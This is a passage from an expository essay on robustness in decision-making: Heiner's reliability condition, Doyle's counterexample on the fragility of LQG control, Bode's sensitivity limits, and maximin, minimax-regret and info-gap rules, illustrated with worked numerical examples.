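An invented example shows how this works for values. An agent represents amounts from $0 to $100 on an internal scale from 0 to 100, and its comparisons of two positions on the scale have a random error with a standard deviation of 5. If the scale is undistorted, the agent picks the larger of two amounts $2 apart 66% of the time. If the first $20 instead take up half the scale and the other $80 take up the rest, two amounts below $20 that are $2 apart are 5 units apart on the scale, and the agent chooses correctly 84% of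 the time. For two amounts above $20 that are $10 apart, its accuracy falls from 98% to 89%.

The mistakes with large amounts cost more, so if all choices are of these two kinds, the distorted scale is better only when at least 69% of them are small. The distortion also causes errors if the agent uses the scale for a different purpose. On the distorted scale, $20 lies at 50 and $100 at 100. An agent that averaged these internal values would treat a sure $20 as equal to an even chance of $100 or nothing, which is worth $50 on average.

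The best distortion depends on the choices an agent faces, so researchers can test whether people adapt. In two studies, psychologists changed factors that determine which distortion earns the most, and participants adjusted both times. This is more direct evidence of adaptation than a correlation across people, because the experimenters controlled the conditions.

Noise probably does not account for all such distortions. *Noise and Bias* describes two experiments, one on judging probabilities and the other on people's extra preference for guaranteed outcomes in lotteries. Neither noise in maximising value nor a mixture of decision rules was enough on its own to explain the choices. A model in which people sometimes maximise value noisily and sometimes take a simpler shortcut explained them better.

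### When to give up a useful response

Late noise concerns how an agent weighs its options, and a related question is which options it should allow itself. In *The Origin of Predictable Behavior* (1983), Heiner argued that an extra option can hurt an agent that makes mistakes, though it can never hurt one that always uses it correctly. His argument needs only an agent that sometimes responds at the wrong time, whereas the earlier argument for coarse rules relied on surprises that nobody could list.

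Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, gives a short derivation. Let p be the probability that the occasion is right for some response. The agent responds on a fraction r of the right occasions and a fraction w of the wrong ones. (This w has nothing to do with the w of selective integration.) Compared with not responding, a response gains g on a right occasion and loses l on a wrong one. Having the response available therefore changes the agent's average payoff by

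p × r × g − (1 − p) × w × l.

This is positive exactly when

r/w > (l/g) × (1 − p)/p,

which is Heiner's reliability condition. The left side measures how well the agent tells right occasions from wrong ones. The right side, which Heiner called the tolerance limit, is the reliability that the situation demands.

Suppose that a response is right on 5% of occasions, and that a correct response gains 10 and a wrong one loses 2. The tolerance limit is then 0.2 × 19 = 3.8. An agent that responds on 90% of the right occasions and 30% of the wrong ones has a ratio of only 90/30 = 3, so it should drop the response. Over 1,000 occasions, it would gain 450 from 45 correct responses but lose 570 from 285 wrong ones.

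The limit depends strongly on how common the right occasions are. If they made up 20% of all occasions, it would fall to 0.8, and even responding at random would be beneficial on average. If they made up only 1%, it would be 19.8. Heiner concluded that a sensible repertoire leaves out actions that would help in rare conditions, and that greater uncertainty makes behaviour more predictable. An error-prone agent does better with a few routines, whereas a perfectly informed optimiser would react to every small change and look erratic.

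This seems to conflict with the ordinary view that routines come from stable surroundings. Langlois reconciles the two with a game in which three specific actions each yield 3 if they match the state of the environment and 0 otherwise, while a general action always yields 2. If the first state occurs 95% of the time, always choosing the action that matches it yields 2.85 on average. If the state keeps changing and the agent reads it correctly 90% of the time, trying to match it yields 2.7. But if the agent is right only half the time, trying to match yields 1.5, so the agent should always take the general action. Behaviour is therefore rigid at both extremes, with the agent repeating a specific action when the environment is stable and the general action when it changes and the agent reads it poorly. The argument also requires that change makes the agent less reliable, which Heiner assumed.

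An agent may be unreliable because its information is poor or because it uses good information badly. *Reliability of Decision Making* (Araki, 1990) describes Heiner's later work, which separates these two causes. The agent receives a message about whether to respond and sometimes misinterprets it. More detailed messages are more accurate but harder to interpret. The figures below are invented, and each pair gives the rates for occasions when responding is right and when it is wrong.

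| Message | Message says "respond" | Agent obeys "respond" / responds anyway | Agent's final responses | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% / 10% | 100% / 0% | 80% / 10% | 8.0 |
| Detailed | 95% / 2% | 95% / 5% | 90.5% / 6.8% | 13.3 |
| Very detailed | 99% / 1% | 90% / 20% | 89.3% / 20.7% | 4.3 |

The very detailed message is the most accurate, but it leads to the least reliable behaviour. The detailed message is the best choice here, even though the agent interprets the simple one perfectly. Heiner showed that, under fairly general conditions, an agent should use information complex enough that it makes some mistakes, but not so complex that the mistakes outweigh the benefit. Araki also reports his view that aspiration levels help an agent stay within this range, because a modest goal requires simpler information.

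Instead of keeping a response as it is or dropping it, an agent can use it more selectively. Suppose the agent responds whenever a signal is strong enough, and the signal is normally distributed with the same spread on right and wrong occasions. If it currently responds on 90% of right occasions and 30% of wrong ones, demanding a stronger signal could change those rates to 57% and 5%. In the example with a limit of 3.8, this would raise its average payoff from −0.12 to 0.19, which is better than the 0 it gets without the response. Dropping the response is best only if the agent cannot tell strong signals from weak ones or cannot keep to the stricter standard.

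### Following a rule when one's exceptions are unreliable

Someone who follows a general rule and is tempted to break it faces Heiner's problem, where the response is "make an exception" and the difficulty is knowing when to make one. A commenter on the forum post *On Being Robust* notes that a rule takes away the choice in each individual case, although everyone knows that breaking it is sometimes better.

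Suppose a bookkeeper never pays an invoice without a matching order. Perhaps 2% of the unmatched invoices are genuine and urgent, and paying one of these at once saves 5. The others are errors or fraud, and paying one costs 20. The tolerance limit is (20/5) × (98/2) = 196. Even if the bookkeeper recognised 98% of the genuine cases, making exceptions would lose money on average if they also paid more than one in 200 of the others. Few people judge invoices that well, so the bookkeeper should keep to the rule even though it will sometimes be wrong.

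Other people can deliberately worsen the bookkeeper's judgement. For example, a fraudster will make an invoice look like a genuine emergency. *A principled conservative impulse* similarly argues that people need not act on an argument just because they cannot refute it on the spot, since bad reasoning often sounds convincing and some people benefit from persuading others of it. In Heiner's terms, such persuasion raises w, the rate of wrong exceptions.

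The rules can still be nuanced. *The Real Rules Have No Exceptions* recommends treating a rule as broken after even one exception, and therefore following only rules that need none. If some exceptions are justified, the criteria for them belong in the rule. The bookkeeper could make it a rule to pay unmatched invoices only after a director has confirmed them in person. If this lets through 70% of the genuine cases and 0.1% of the others, the ratio is 700, well above the limit. The bookkeeper sets the criteria beforehand, when nobody is pressing for payment, and can apply them without judging how urgent a case feels.

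The agent still has to estimate r and w, and may be as wrong about its own reliability as about anything else. Keeping a record helps. The bookkeeper can note which invoices they would have paid, without paying them. But they would have to judge about 600 bad invoices without a mistake to be reasonably sure that their error rate on such invoices is below one in 200. The record must also include the kind of bad invoice they are most likely to mistake for a good one. When a wrong exception does little harm and justified exceptions are common, far fewer cases are enough, and a strict rule is also less necessary.

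### What remains of the charge of irrationality

Selective integration and Heiner's condition are both consistent with expected-utility maximisation. In both, the best procedure is the one with the highest average payoff once the agent's errors are included. An agent that knew its late noise could calculate the best w, and Heiner's reliability condition is itself an expected-utility calculation. The procedures outperform only a calculation that assumes the agent makes no errors.

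The philosopher John Pollock reached a related conclusion from cases in which an agent cannot perform the act it chooses, or cannot even try. Suppose one act is worth 100 but the agent succeeds at it only 30% of the time, while another is worth 50 and always succeeds. Comparing the acts as if both were sure to succeed favours the first, although attempting it is worth only 30 on average. If the agent can still perform the second act after failing at the first, the policy of trying the first and falling back on the second is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 65. Pollock proposed applying classical decision theory to such conditional policies instead of to acts.

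An essay published by Edge argues, as Simon did, for a standard that real agents can meet. It proposes bounded optimality, a standard developed in artificial intelligence research that judges a decision by the time it takes as well as its quality. A research programme called resource rationality applies the same idea to human thinking.

This defence can become too easy. Howes, Lewis and Singh (2014) explain that theories of this kind assume, rather than test, that people behave optimally within certain limits. If people do worse than predicted, the researcher revises the account of their limits. Doing so can reveal what the limits are, but it is not evidence that people are rational. To get such evidence, researchers would have to measure the noise separately, or change it and predict how behaviour will respond.

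The cyclic choices are still inconsistent, whatever their cause. They did no harm in the experiments because the options in each cycle had equal value, and Tsetsos and colleagues argue that cycles appear only when options have an unusual structure. But someone who found such options could profit by charging the decision maker for each exchange. The case for selective integration also depends on late noise that the agent cannot avoid. A person choosing between three job candidates can avoid it by writing down the scores and adding them up. Someone who has pen and paper but still gives the lower scores less weight is making an ordinary mistake.

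## Optimal controllers that fail after a small model error

In most of the comparisons so far, an optimiser with a wrong model did somewhat worse than a simpler rule, but in feedback control, an optimal controller can fail completely when its model is wrong by a few per cent. The reasons for this failure are unusually clear because engineers can calculate exactly how large an error a controller tolerates.

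### Feedback and the gain margin

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and adjusts an input to keep the system near a target. Suppose that the temperature of a chemical reactor runs away if nobody intervenes, so that a deviation of x degrees from the target grows at x degrees per minute. The controller applies cooling that should lower the temperature by kx degrees per minute. If the cooler is really m times as strong as the designer assumed, the deviation changes at a rate of

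(1 − mk)x.

The deviation shrinks if mk is greater than 1 and grows without limit if mk is less than 1. With k = 3, the controller fails only if the cooler has less than a third of its assumed strength. Engineers call the strength of a response its gain, and the range of m over which the controller keeps control its gain margin.

The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, chooses k to minimise the total of qx² + u² over time, where u is the cooling and q sets the weight on deviations relative to cooling effort. For this reactor the best value is k = 1 + √(1 + q). This is always at least 2, so the reactor remains stable if the cooler has more than half its assumed strength, and a cooler that is too strong never causes a runaway.

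The same guarantee holds for larger systems if the controller measures every relevant quantity exactly and acts continuously. It also covers lags of up to 60 degrees, or a sixth of a cycle. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) compares an LQR-based controller with another whose margins are equally large, and counts it as an advantage that the LQR margins are guaranteed in every flight condition.

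A digital controller, which acts only at intervals, loses this protection. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a digital LQR cannot tolerate a gain increase of more than 2√r, where r is the penalty on control effort. With r = 0.0001, that limit is 2%. The control engineer Postlethwaite wrote in an e-mail (2000) that the margins approach those of a continuous controller as the digital controller acts more often.

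### Doyle's counterexample

Few controllers can measure everything. The linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller works from noisy measurements of part of the system. It estimates the system's full state with a Kalman filter, the method that was optimal for the baker, and applies the LQR formula to the estimates as if they were exact. If the model is right, no other controller has a lower average cost. LQG therefore deals with noise as expected-utility maximisation requires, but it treats the model as certain.

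In 1978 John Doyle, then an engineer at Honeywell, showed that LQG has no guaranteed gain margin. His example has two quantities:

x₁ changes at a rate of x₁ + x₂ + w,
x₂ changes at a rate of x₂ + mu + w.

Here w is a random disturbance of strength σ that pushes both quantities equally, and u is the control input. The controller measures only x₁, with noise of strength 1, and minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². It assumes that m = 1.

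The optimal input is −f times the sum of the two estimates, with f = 2 + √(4 + q). The filter compares the measured x₁ with its prediction and corrects both estimates at a rate of d times the difference, with d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Together, the two quantities and their two estimates settle down only if every coefficient of a certain fourth-degree polynomial is positive. Two of these coefficients depend on m, which gives the conditions

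d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df > 0 and 1 + (1 − m)df > 0.

Solving them for m gives

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q = σ = 1, both d and f are 4.24, and m must lie between 0.875 and 1.056. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.92. With q = σ = 10,000, the upper limit falls to 1.0001, so an input that acts 0.01% too strongly makes the system unstable. No choice of q and σ can raise the upper limit above 1 + 1/16 = 1.0625, because d and f are always at least 4.

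An LQR that measured both quantities exactly would need only m > 2/f, which is m > 0.47 when q = 1. LQG does much worse because its filter predicts the system's movements partly from the controller's own inputs. If the inputs act more strongly than assumed, x₂ moves further than predicted. The filter treats the discrepancy as an effect of w, which pushes both quantities equally, so it corrects the estimates in the wrong proportions, and the controller then acts on those estimates.

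Doyle showed that there is no minimum amount of model error that all LQG controllers can tolerate. Each particular design can still tolerate some error, and *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) calculates an amount for each. Doyle also noted that the margins shrink when the designer reduces the penalty on control effort or assumes a stronger disturbance, two adjustments that engineers had often considered ways to make a controller less sensitive.

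Estimating m from data can solve the problem, but the most fragile systems need the most data. Lee and colleagues studied a digital version of Doyle's example in which the sensor noise and the penalty on effort both equal a small number s. They proved that, for a given way of collecting data and a large number of trials N, the extra cost of learning m is at least proportional to 1/(N s^1.5), whatever learning method the agent uses. Making s 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the data needed by 1,000. More data cannot correct a model with the wrong structure. If the designer fixes one coefficient at a value that is wrong by ε, the extra cost is roughly proportional to ε²/s^1.5 however long the agent learns.

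### A rule of thumb on the same system

The chemical engineer Sigurd Skogestad later recalculated the example in a letter to Doyle and added a PID controller, the most common type in industry, which sets the input from the current deviation, the accumulated past deviation and the deviation's rate of change. Lund University's *Lecture 3* notes that such simple controllers typically give robust and predictable performance even though models are rarely perfect. Skogestad chose the controller's three constants using SIMC, his own rule of thumb, and pretended that the system drifts when pushed but does not run away. This is a larger model error than any Doyle considered.

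The table gives Doyle's results for q = σ = 1, except for the fourth row and the last column, which follow from his equations. The last column shows the average cost if the model is exactly right. The delays are in the model's unit of time, in which an uncontrolled deviation in x₂ grows 2.7-fold.

| Controller | Values of m it tolerates | Longest delay it tolerates | Cost if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|
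| LQG | 0.92 to 1.06 | 0.13 | 401 |
| LQR, with exact measurements of both quantities | above 0.47 | 0.27 | 21 |
| PID with SIMC tuning | above 0.33 | 0.08 | unlimited |
| LQG designed for fictitious noise of 100 | 0.77 to 1.35 | 0.16 | 1,020 |
| LQG designed for fictitious noise of 1,000,000 | 0.52 to 6.05 | 0.25 | 240,000 |

The PID controller tolerates by far the largest errors in gain, although it measures only x₁. But it tolerates the least delay, because it reacts about nine times as fast as the LQG controller. It also amplifies the fastest noise 1,000-fold. Doyle's model contains noise at all speeds, so the average cost of the PID controller's inputs is infinite in that model. With a real sensor, an additional filter would keep the cost finite. The rule of thumb therefore protects better against errors in gain, but it protects less against delay and performs much worse under noise.

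The last two rows show a remedy that Doyle suggested in 1978. The designer sets up the filter as if there were a large disturbance in x₂, where the control input acts. The filter then relies less on its predictions of the input's effect and more on the measurements. This resembles the baker's choice of a filter that assumes too much change. In Skogestad's calculations, fictitious noise of 10¹² restored almost the whole LQR margin.

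Added noise improves robustness only if it enters in the right place. When Skogestad instead increased the disturbance that pushes both quantities equally, the upper limit fell from 1.06 to 1.0000002. The amount of noise also matters. A moderate amount makes the upper margin about six times as wide and raises the cost 2.5-fold, but restoring most of the LQR margin raises the cost 600-fold. The designer therefore has to decide separately how much extra cost to accept for robustness. More accurate sensors would make these increases much smaller, since most of the extra cost comes from reacting to measurement noise.

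A more direct remedy is to treat m as uncertain. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used a digital version of Doyle's system whose optimal controller tolerates gains only from 0.9802 to 1.0007. They first searched for a controller by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm keeps adjusting a controller to improve its score. The resulting controller had a cost 8% above the optimum and was still fragile, tolerating gains from 0.9633 to 1.0109. They then varied the gain at random during training, by up to 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. Larger variations widened the margins but raised the cost. Stronger random disturbances would not have widened the margins, because in this example they make the optimal controller's margins smaller.

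If m lies outside the range that a controller tolerates, deviations grow without limit. An agent that gave even a small probability to m = 1.1 would therefore calculate an infinite long-run expected cost for Doyle's LQG controller and reject it, so optimisation itself is largely not to blame for the failure. But the agent has to think of this possibility first, and nothing in the LQG calculation would prompt it to do so.

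Skogestad also asked Doyle whether the problem matters in practice. LQG is now used almost everywhere as part of model predictive control, which recalculates an optimal plan at every step, yet engineers rarely mention poor margins. He wondered whether they avoid the problem by choosing reasonable settings. His table shows that even ordinary settings such as q = σ = 1 do not prevent it in Doyle's example, but the example is unusual because one disturbance pushes both quantities equally.

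### Why feedback cannot reduce every disturbance

Some of these trade-offs apply to every controller, however the designer arrived at it. Let S(ω) be the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance of frequency ω. Feedback reduces the disturbance if S is below 1 and amplifies it if S is above 1. Bode's sensitivity integral, named after the engineer Hendrik Bode, states that

∫ ln S(ω) dω = π × (p₁ + p₂ + …), taken over all frequencies from zero up,

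where the p's are the rates at which the uncontrolled system runs away. For a stable system the right-hand side is zero, so any reduction at some frequencies requires an equal amplification at others, measured in logarithms. For an unstable system the amplification must exceed the reduction.

Stein (2003) compares the designer to a ditch digger who can move dirt but never get rid of it. The dirt is the system's sensitivity to disturbances, which the designer can reduce at some frequencies only by increasing it at others. Automated design methods let the designer make this trade-off without seeing where sensitivity has increased.

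In theory, LQR never amplifies a disturbance at any frequency. This doesn't break the law, because the integral takes the form above only if the combined response of system and controller fades quickly enough at high frequencies (Frazzoli, 2011, *Lecture 16*). In the LQR model the response fades more slowly, which subtracts a term from the right-hand side. Real sensors and motors add lags that make the response fade faster, so a real controller has to amplify some disturbances. In *Robust and optimal control* (1996), Doyle said that LQR's guarantees had turned out to have "no practical value" and called the idea of guaranteed margins "a bit silly".

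The amplification would be harmless if the designer could spread it thinly over all high frequencies. Stein explains that this is impossible because nobody knows how a physical system responds above a certain frequency Ω. All the amplification must therefore fit below Ω. If a system runs away at rate p, even a controller that only keeps it from running away must amplify disturbances by at least

e^(πp/Ω)

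at some frequency below Ω. The larger this factor is, the smaller the model error that can cause a loss of control.

Balancing a stick on one's hand shows the effect. A stick of length L falls away from vertical at a rate of p = √(g/L), where g is the acceleration of gravity, and people can respond reliably up to about two cycles per second. However skilled the person is, the amplification is at least 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 7.5 for a 15-centimetre stick. Most people can balance the first but not the second.

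Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds, without control, its nose would swing away at a rate of 6 per second, about as fast as a 30-centimetre stick falls. The flexing of its frame and the speed of its computers limited reliable control to 40 radians per second, or about six cycles per second. Given the performance the designers wanted at low frequencies, Bode's integral implies an amplification of at least 1.75, which rules out the military's standard phase margin of 45 degrees. Several teams nevertheless searched for an acceptable controller with modern design methods, and discovered only late in the project that none existed. The aircraft flew under a special exemption, with a phase margin of about 35 degrees. Stein concludes, as a rule of thumb, that the limit of reliable control, Ω, should be at least ten times the rate of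 the instability, p.

### Robust to expected errors only

Doyle and the physicist J. M. Carlson later extended this lesson beyond control engineering. In *Highly optimized tolerance*, they argue that natural selection and engineering produce systems that balance yield, the cost of resources and risk, and that the best balance still allows occasional very large failures. These systems are efficient and withstand the disturbances they were designed for, but they are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unexpected disturbances.

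In an invented example, a forest is 100 kilometres long, and a fire burns everything between the nearest firebreaks on either side. The manager can afford four firebreaks and knows that fires have always started in the western half. The best plan is to divide the west into four sections of 12.5 kilometres and leave the east as one section of 50. A fire in the west then burns 12.5 kilometres, compared with 20 if the firebreaks were evenly spaced, but a fire in the east burns 50. The optimised plan still burns less on average as long as fewer than 20% of fires start in the east.

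Carlson and Doyle support their argument with similar mathematical models, in which something spreads through connected sites on a grid. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* (2000) reports that even a small amount of design produces the pattern. The models demonstrate a mechanism, but they do not show how often it causes failures in real organisms and machines, or that simple designs are safe. In the example, even spacing does better only because it happens to protect the east as well.

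Engineers responded to Doyle's counterexample by developing methods that guard against model error. One of these, H∞ control, minimises the worst amplification at any frequency instead of the average cost. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, found that controllers designed by H∞ and several other methods can fail after tiny changes in their own coefficients. Such changes can occur when a computer rounds a number, so the error is in carrying out the decision, not in the model of the system.

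In the first example, the designer wanted the controller to tolerate the largest possible increase in gain. The resulting controller tolerated a 3.5-fold increase but lost control when the gain fell by just 0.08%. A much simpler controller with arbitrarily chosen coefficients tolerated gains from 0.79 to 1.25.

In a published comment a year later, Pertti Mäkilä objected that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor and that a better criterion would solve it. In *Fragility problem revisited*, Moreira and Basilio recalculated the examples and largely agreed, finding that the original measure of fragility could be extremely misleading. According to that measure, a controller for a magnetic suspension could tolerate changes of only about 10⁻¹³% in its coefficients. The change that would make it fail was 80% of a coefficient of about 1,500, but the measure divided this change by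 the overall size of the coefficients, the largest of which was about 8 × 10¹⁷. If every coefficient may change by the same percentage, the controller tolerates changes of 6.6%.

After an error in its original coefficients was corrected, the controller in the first example still failed when its gain fell by 0.35%. Moreira and Basilio blamed the criterion, because maximising the tolerance for increases in gain had left little tolerance for decreases. When they optimised for both, the controller tolerated gains from 0.75 to 1.50 and 14% changes in its coefficients, and did better than the arbitrary controller on every measure. The arbitrary controller's coefficients were also close to the optimum for another criterion, tolerance of errors added to the system's modelled response.

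## Decision rules that trade performance for robustness

Engineers who widen a controller's margins accept worse performance when the model is right in exchange for robustness when it is wrong. Several general decision rules involve the same trade. They suit an agent that has no single probability for each state of the world, or doesn't trust the probabilities it has.

### Four rules on one payoff table

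Suppose a farmer has to choose a crop without knowing whether the summer will be wet or dry. The farmer's best guess is a 30% chance of a dry summer, but any figure from 20% to 60% seems possible. The payoffs are utilities.

| Crop | Wet summer | Dry summer | Expected utility at 30% dry | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Lowest expected utility, 20% to 60% dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potatoes | 12 | 0 | 8.4 | 0 | 6 | 4.8 |
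| Maize | 10 | 3 | 7.9 | 3 | 3 | 5.8 |
| Barley | 8 | 5 | 7.1 | 5 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Sorghum | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

An agent that maximises expected utility using its best guess chooses potatoes. An agent that uses maximin, a rule the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, chooses the act whose worst payoff is highest, which is sorghum. Maximin requires no probabilities, but it ignores everything except the worst case. *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) illustrates this with sealed envelopes. One holds $2, $10,234 or $4 million, and another holds $201 or $202. Under maximin, the agent opens the second because its worst payoff is $201 rather than $2.

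Minimax regret selects the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is the gap between a payoff and the best one available in the same state. If the summer is dry, a farmer who planted potatoes gets 0 instead of the 6 that sorghum would have yielded, a regret of 6. Maize has a regret of 2 in a wet summer and 3 in a dry one, and every other crop has a largest regret above 3, so the farmer plants maize. However, the result can depend on options that the farmer would never choose. If chickpeas were also available, yielding 0 in a wet summer and 10 in a dry one, the dry-summer regret would rise to 7 for maize but only 5 for barley, and the farmer would switch to barley.

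The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maximin over a set of probability distributions in 1989. The agent calculates each act's expected utility under every distribution in the set and picks the act with the highest minimum, which here is barley. The rule is the same as ordinary expected-utility maximisation if the set contains a single distribution, and the same as plain maximin if it contains all possible distributions. On average, barley gives the farmer 1.3 less than potatoes if the chance of a dry summer is 30%, and 1.4 more if it is 60%.

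*Lecture Notes on Robust-Satisficing Behavior* (Ben-Haim, 2020) describes a well-known pattern of choices that this rule can explain. One urn holds 49 white balls and 51 black ones, and a second holds 100 white and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn when black wins $1,000, and also when white does. No single probability fits both choices. Someone who prefers the first urn for black must think that less than 51% of the second urn is black. They must then think that more than 49% of it is white, so they should prefer the second urn when white wins. But an agent that considers any share of white from 40% to 60% possible, and judges each bet by its worst case, counts its chance in the second urn as 40% both times and so prefers the first.

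### Requiring an outcome that is good enough

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed a different rule, called robust satisficing, as part of his info-gap theory. The agent has a best estimate but does not know how wrong it might be. It sets a required outcome and picks the act that would still achieve that outcome under the largest error in the estimate.

Suppose an agent estimates that act A will yield 10 and act B will yield 8. Each unit of error in the estimate lowers the outcome by 4 under A but only by 1 under B. To achieve a required outcome R, the error can be at most (10 − R)/4 under A and 8 − R under B.

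| Required outcome | Error that A tolerates | Error that B tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 7.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 7.5 | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | cannot meet it |

With a requirement of 6, the agent should choose B. Above 7.33, the ranking reverses and A is more robust. A higher requirement always leaves less room for error, and an agent that needs the full 10 has none.

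A maximin agent would have to specify how large the error could be. If the error could be as large as 1, the worst outcomes are 6 for A and 7 for B, so the agent picks B. But if the agent needs 7.5 to survive, A is the better choice, because it still yields 7.5 under somewhat larger errors than B does. Ben-Haim argues that agents often know what they need better than they know how wrong they might be.

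*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) applies the rule to a student choosing between colleges. The standard advice is to score each college on features such as its biology teaching and social life, weight the features by importance, and add up the scores. But the student may misjudge the colleges, want different things in two years, or end up with an unpleasant roommate. Schwartz and colleagues argue that probabilities for such things mean very little. They advise the student to ask how wrong the estimates could be before a college stopped being satisfactory. They recommend this even to someone with unlimited computing power, because the problem is a lack of information.

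### When the more robust act is more likely to succeed

Robust satisficing can improve the chance of success even though it uses no probabilities. In the example, the same error affects both acts. With a requirement of 6, A succeeds if the error is at most 1, and B succeeds if it is at most 2. B therefore succeeds whenever A does, so it is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of different errors.

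Ben-Haim's *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* generalises this in a "proxy theorem". The theorem covers outcomes that depend on a single uncertain number and change in only one direction as that number rises. For these, the more robust act is also the more likely to succeed exactly when a condition called coherence holds. Coherence roughly means that the agent's measure of error reflects something of the errors' true probabilities. It holds automatically if neither the probabilities nor the measure of error depends on the act, as with A and B.

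Now suppose each act has its own error. A's is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and B's anywhere from 0 to 4. With a requirement of 6, A always succeeds and B succeeds only half the time, yet B tolerates the larger error. The agent could correct for this by measuring each error relative to its usual size, but that requires some knowledge of the probabilities. Ben-Haim suggests that evolution or learning could lead agents to suitable measures without their being aware of it.

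Foraging is one of his main applications. Suppose an animal expects to find 100 calories if it stays where it is. If it moves, it expects to find 130 but use 20 on the way, for a net gain of 110. If it needs 60 calories to survive, it can stay and survive even if it finds 40% less than expected. If it moves, it must find 80, so it can survive a shortfall of only 38%. It should therefore stay, even though it expects to gain more by moving. If it needed more than 67 calories, it should move. If percentage errors are equally likely in both places, these choices also give it the best chance of survival.

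Maximising the chance of success is a form of expected-utility maximisation that assigns a utility of 1 to every outcome that meets the requirement and 0 to every other. That utility function suits an animal that will starve below a threshold, but most agents also care about how much they get above it. Suppose the error that affects both A and B is 0.5 in nine cases out of ten and 1.5 in the tenth. A then yields 7.6 on average and B yields 7.4, but A falls to 4 in the tenth case, below a requirement of 6 that B always meets. Which act is better depends on how much harm that shortfall does.

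### Do people choose robustly?

In *Robust versus optimal strategies for two-alternative forced choice tasks*, Zacksenhouse, Bogacz and Holmes (2010) looked for robust strategies in data from 80 people. Twenty judged the direction of moving patterns and earned one cent per correct answer. The other 60 judged whether a display was mostly full of stars or mostly empty. Each block of trials lasted four or seven minutes, with a delay after every answer. People who took longer over each decision made fewer mistakes but completed fewer trials.

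In the standard model of such tasks, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If the person sets the threshold to maximise the reward rate, the decision time as a fraction of the total delay between decisions must be

1 ÷ [1/(p ln((1 − p)/p)) + 1/(1 − 2p)],

where p is the error rate. This fraction is 17% at an error rate of 10% and peaks at 19% at an error rate of about 17%. It is close to zero for very easy tasks, which need only a glance, and for nearly impossible ones, where guessing at once is best.

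The 30% of participants who earned the most were close to this curve. Most of the others took too long. Selecting people by earnings favours this result, because being near the curve increases earnings. However, being away from it does not reduce earnings much. In one condition, a threshold 25% too high or too low reduces the reward rate by only about 1.3%.

Uncertainty about the delays could explain the slowness. Longer delays between trials make it worth spending more time on each decision. A maximin agent prepares for the longest delay it considers possible, so it decides more slowly than an optimiser. If it allows for delays a fraction α longer than its estimate, and the estimate is right, its curve is the optimal curve multiplied by 1 + α. A robust satisficer instead chooses the threshold that would still achieve a required reward rate under the longest delay.

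Maximin fitted the data best. The data were about 14 times as likely under maximin as under robust satisficing, and 43 times as likely as under a model in which people value accuracy for its own sake. Among the top earners, these models fitted about equally well. Neither robust rule fitted well when Zacksenhouse and colleagues assumed that people were uncertain about the quality of the evidence rather than about the delays.

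But maximin fits the data only if people were implausibly uncertain about the delays. For the middle 60% of earners, the best-fitting α was 1.02, so they would have been preparing for delays about twice as long as they estimated. For the bottom 10%, it was 5.84. Yet the basic delays lasted only half a second to two seconds and were the same throughout each block. Anything else that slowed people down by a constant proportion would fit the data equally well.

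Evans, Bennett and Brown (2018), in *Optimal or not; depends on the task*, point out that almost all such studies used fast tasks, in which the best strategy is to hurry. They slowed the task down so that the best strategy was quite cautious, and their results differed from the earlier finding that people are too cautious. This counts against maximin with a fixed α, which predicts that people will be too slow in both kinds of task.

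Zacksenhouse and colleagues proposed more direct tests. If maximin is the explanation, people who are bad at judging time should take longer to decide. Robust satisficing may fit better when people earn a fixed prize for reaching a set score. In the original experiments, participants earned something for every correct answer, so no particular score mattered.

### Robust only near the estimate

Sniedovich has made the most persistent criticism of info-gap theory. He first proves that it is a special case of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as radically different from existing theories. In the maximin version, the agent chooses both an act and an error size h. It receives a payoff of h if the act meets the requirement under every error up to h, and nothing otherwise. With a requirement of 6, an agent that chooses B should pick h = 2, because with any larger h it would receive nothing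 in the worst case. Maximin then chooses the same act as robust satisficing. Ben-Haim accepts that each method can represent the other's choices, but replies that the agent needs different information to use them.

The more serious charge is that the method checks for the worst case only near one estimate. Suppose an act C yields 12 under every error except those between 1 and 1.2, where it yields 5. If the act must yield at least 6, C tolerates an error of only 1, so a robust satisficer prefers B, which tolerates 2. But if the error could be as large as 50, C is surely the better choice, because it fails only between 1 and 1.2, while B fails under every error above 2.

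Schwartz and colleagues describe the rule as choosing the option that is good enough "under the widest range of possible future states of the world". Sniedovich objects in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010) that the method is not designed to find that option, and it fails to do so in the case of act C. The problem cannot arise when a single error makes every act steadily worse, as with A and B.

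The choice can also depend heavily on the estimate. Sniedovich considers an investor who divides money between two assets and requires a value of at least 10 per unit invested. If the investor estimates the assets' values at 16 and 14, the most robust division puts 60% in the first asset. If the estimates are 20 and 10, the most robust division puts everything in the first asset. If the true values then turn out to be 8 and 22, the investor gets 8 and misses the requirement, whereas an equal division would have yielded 15.

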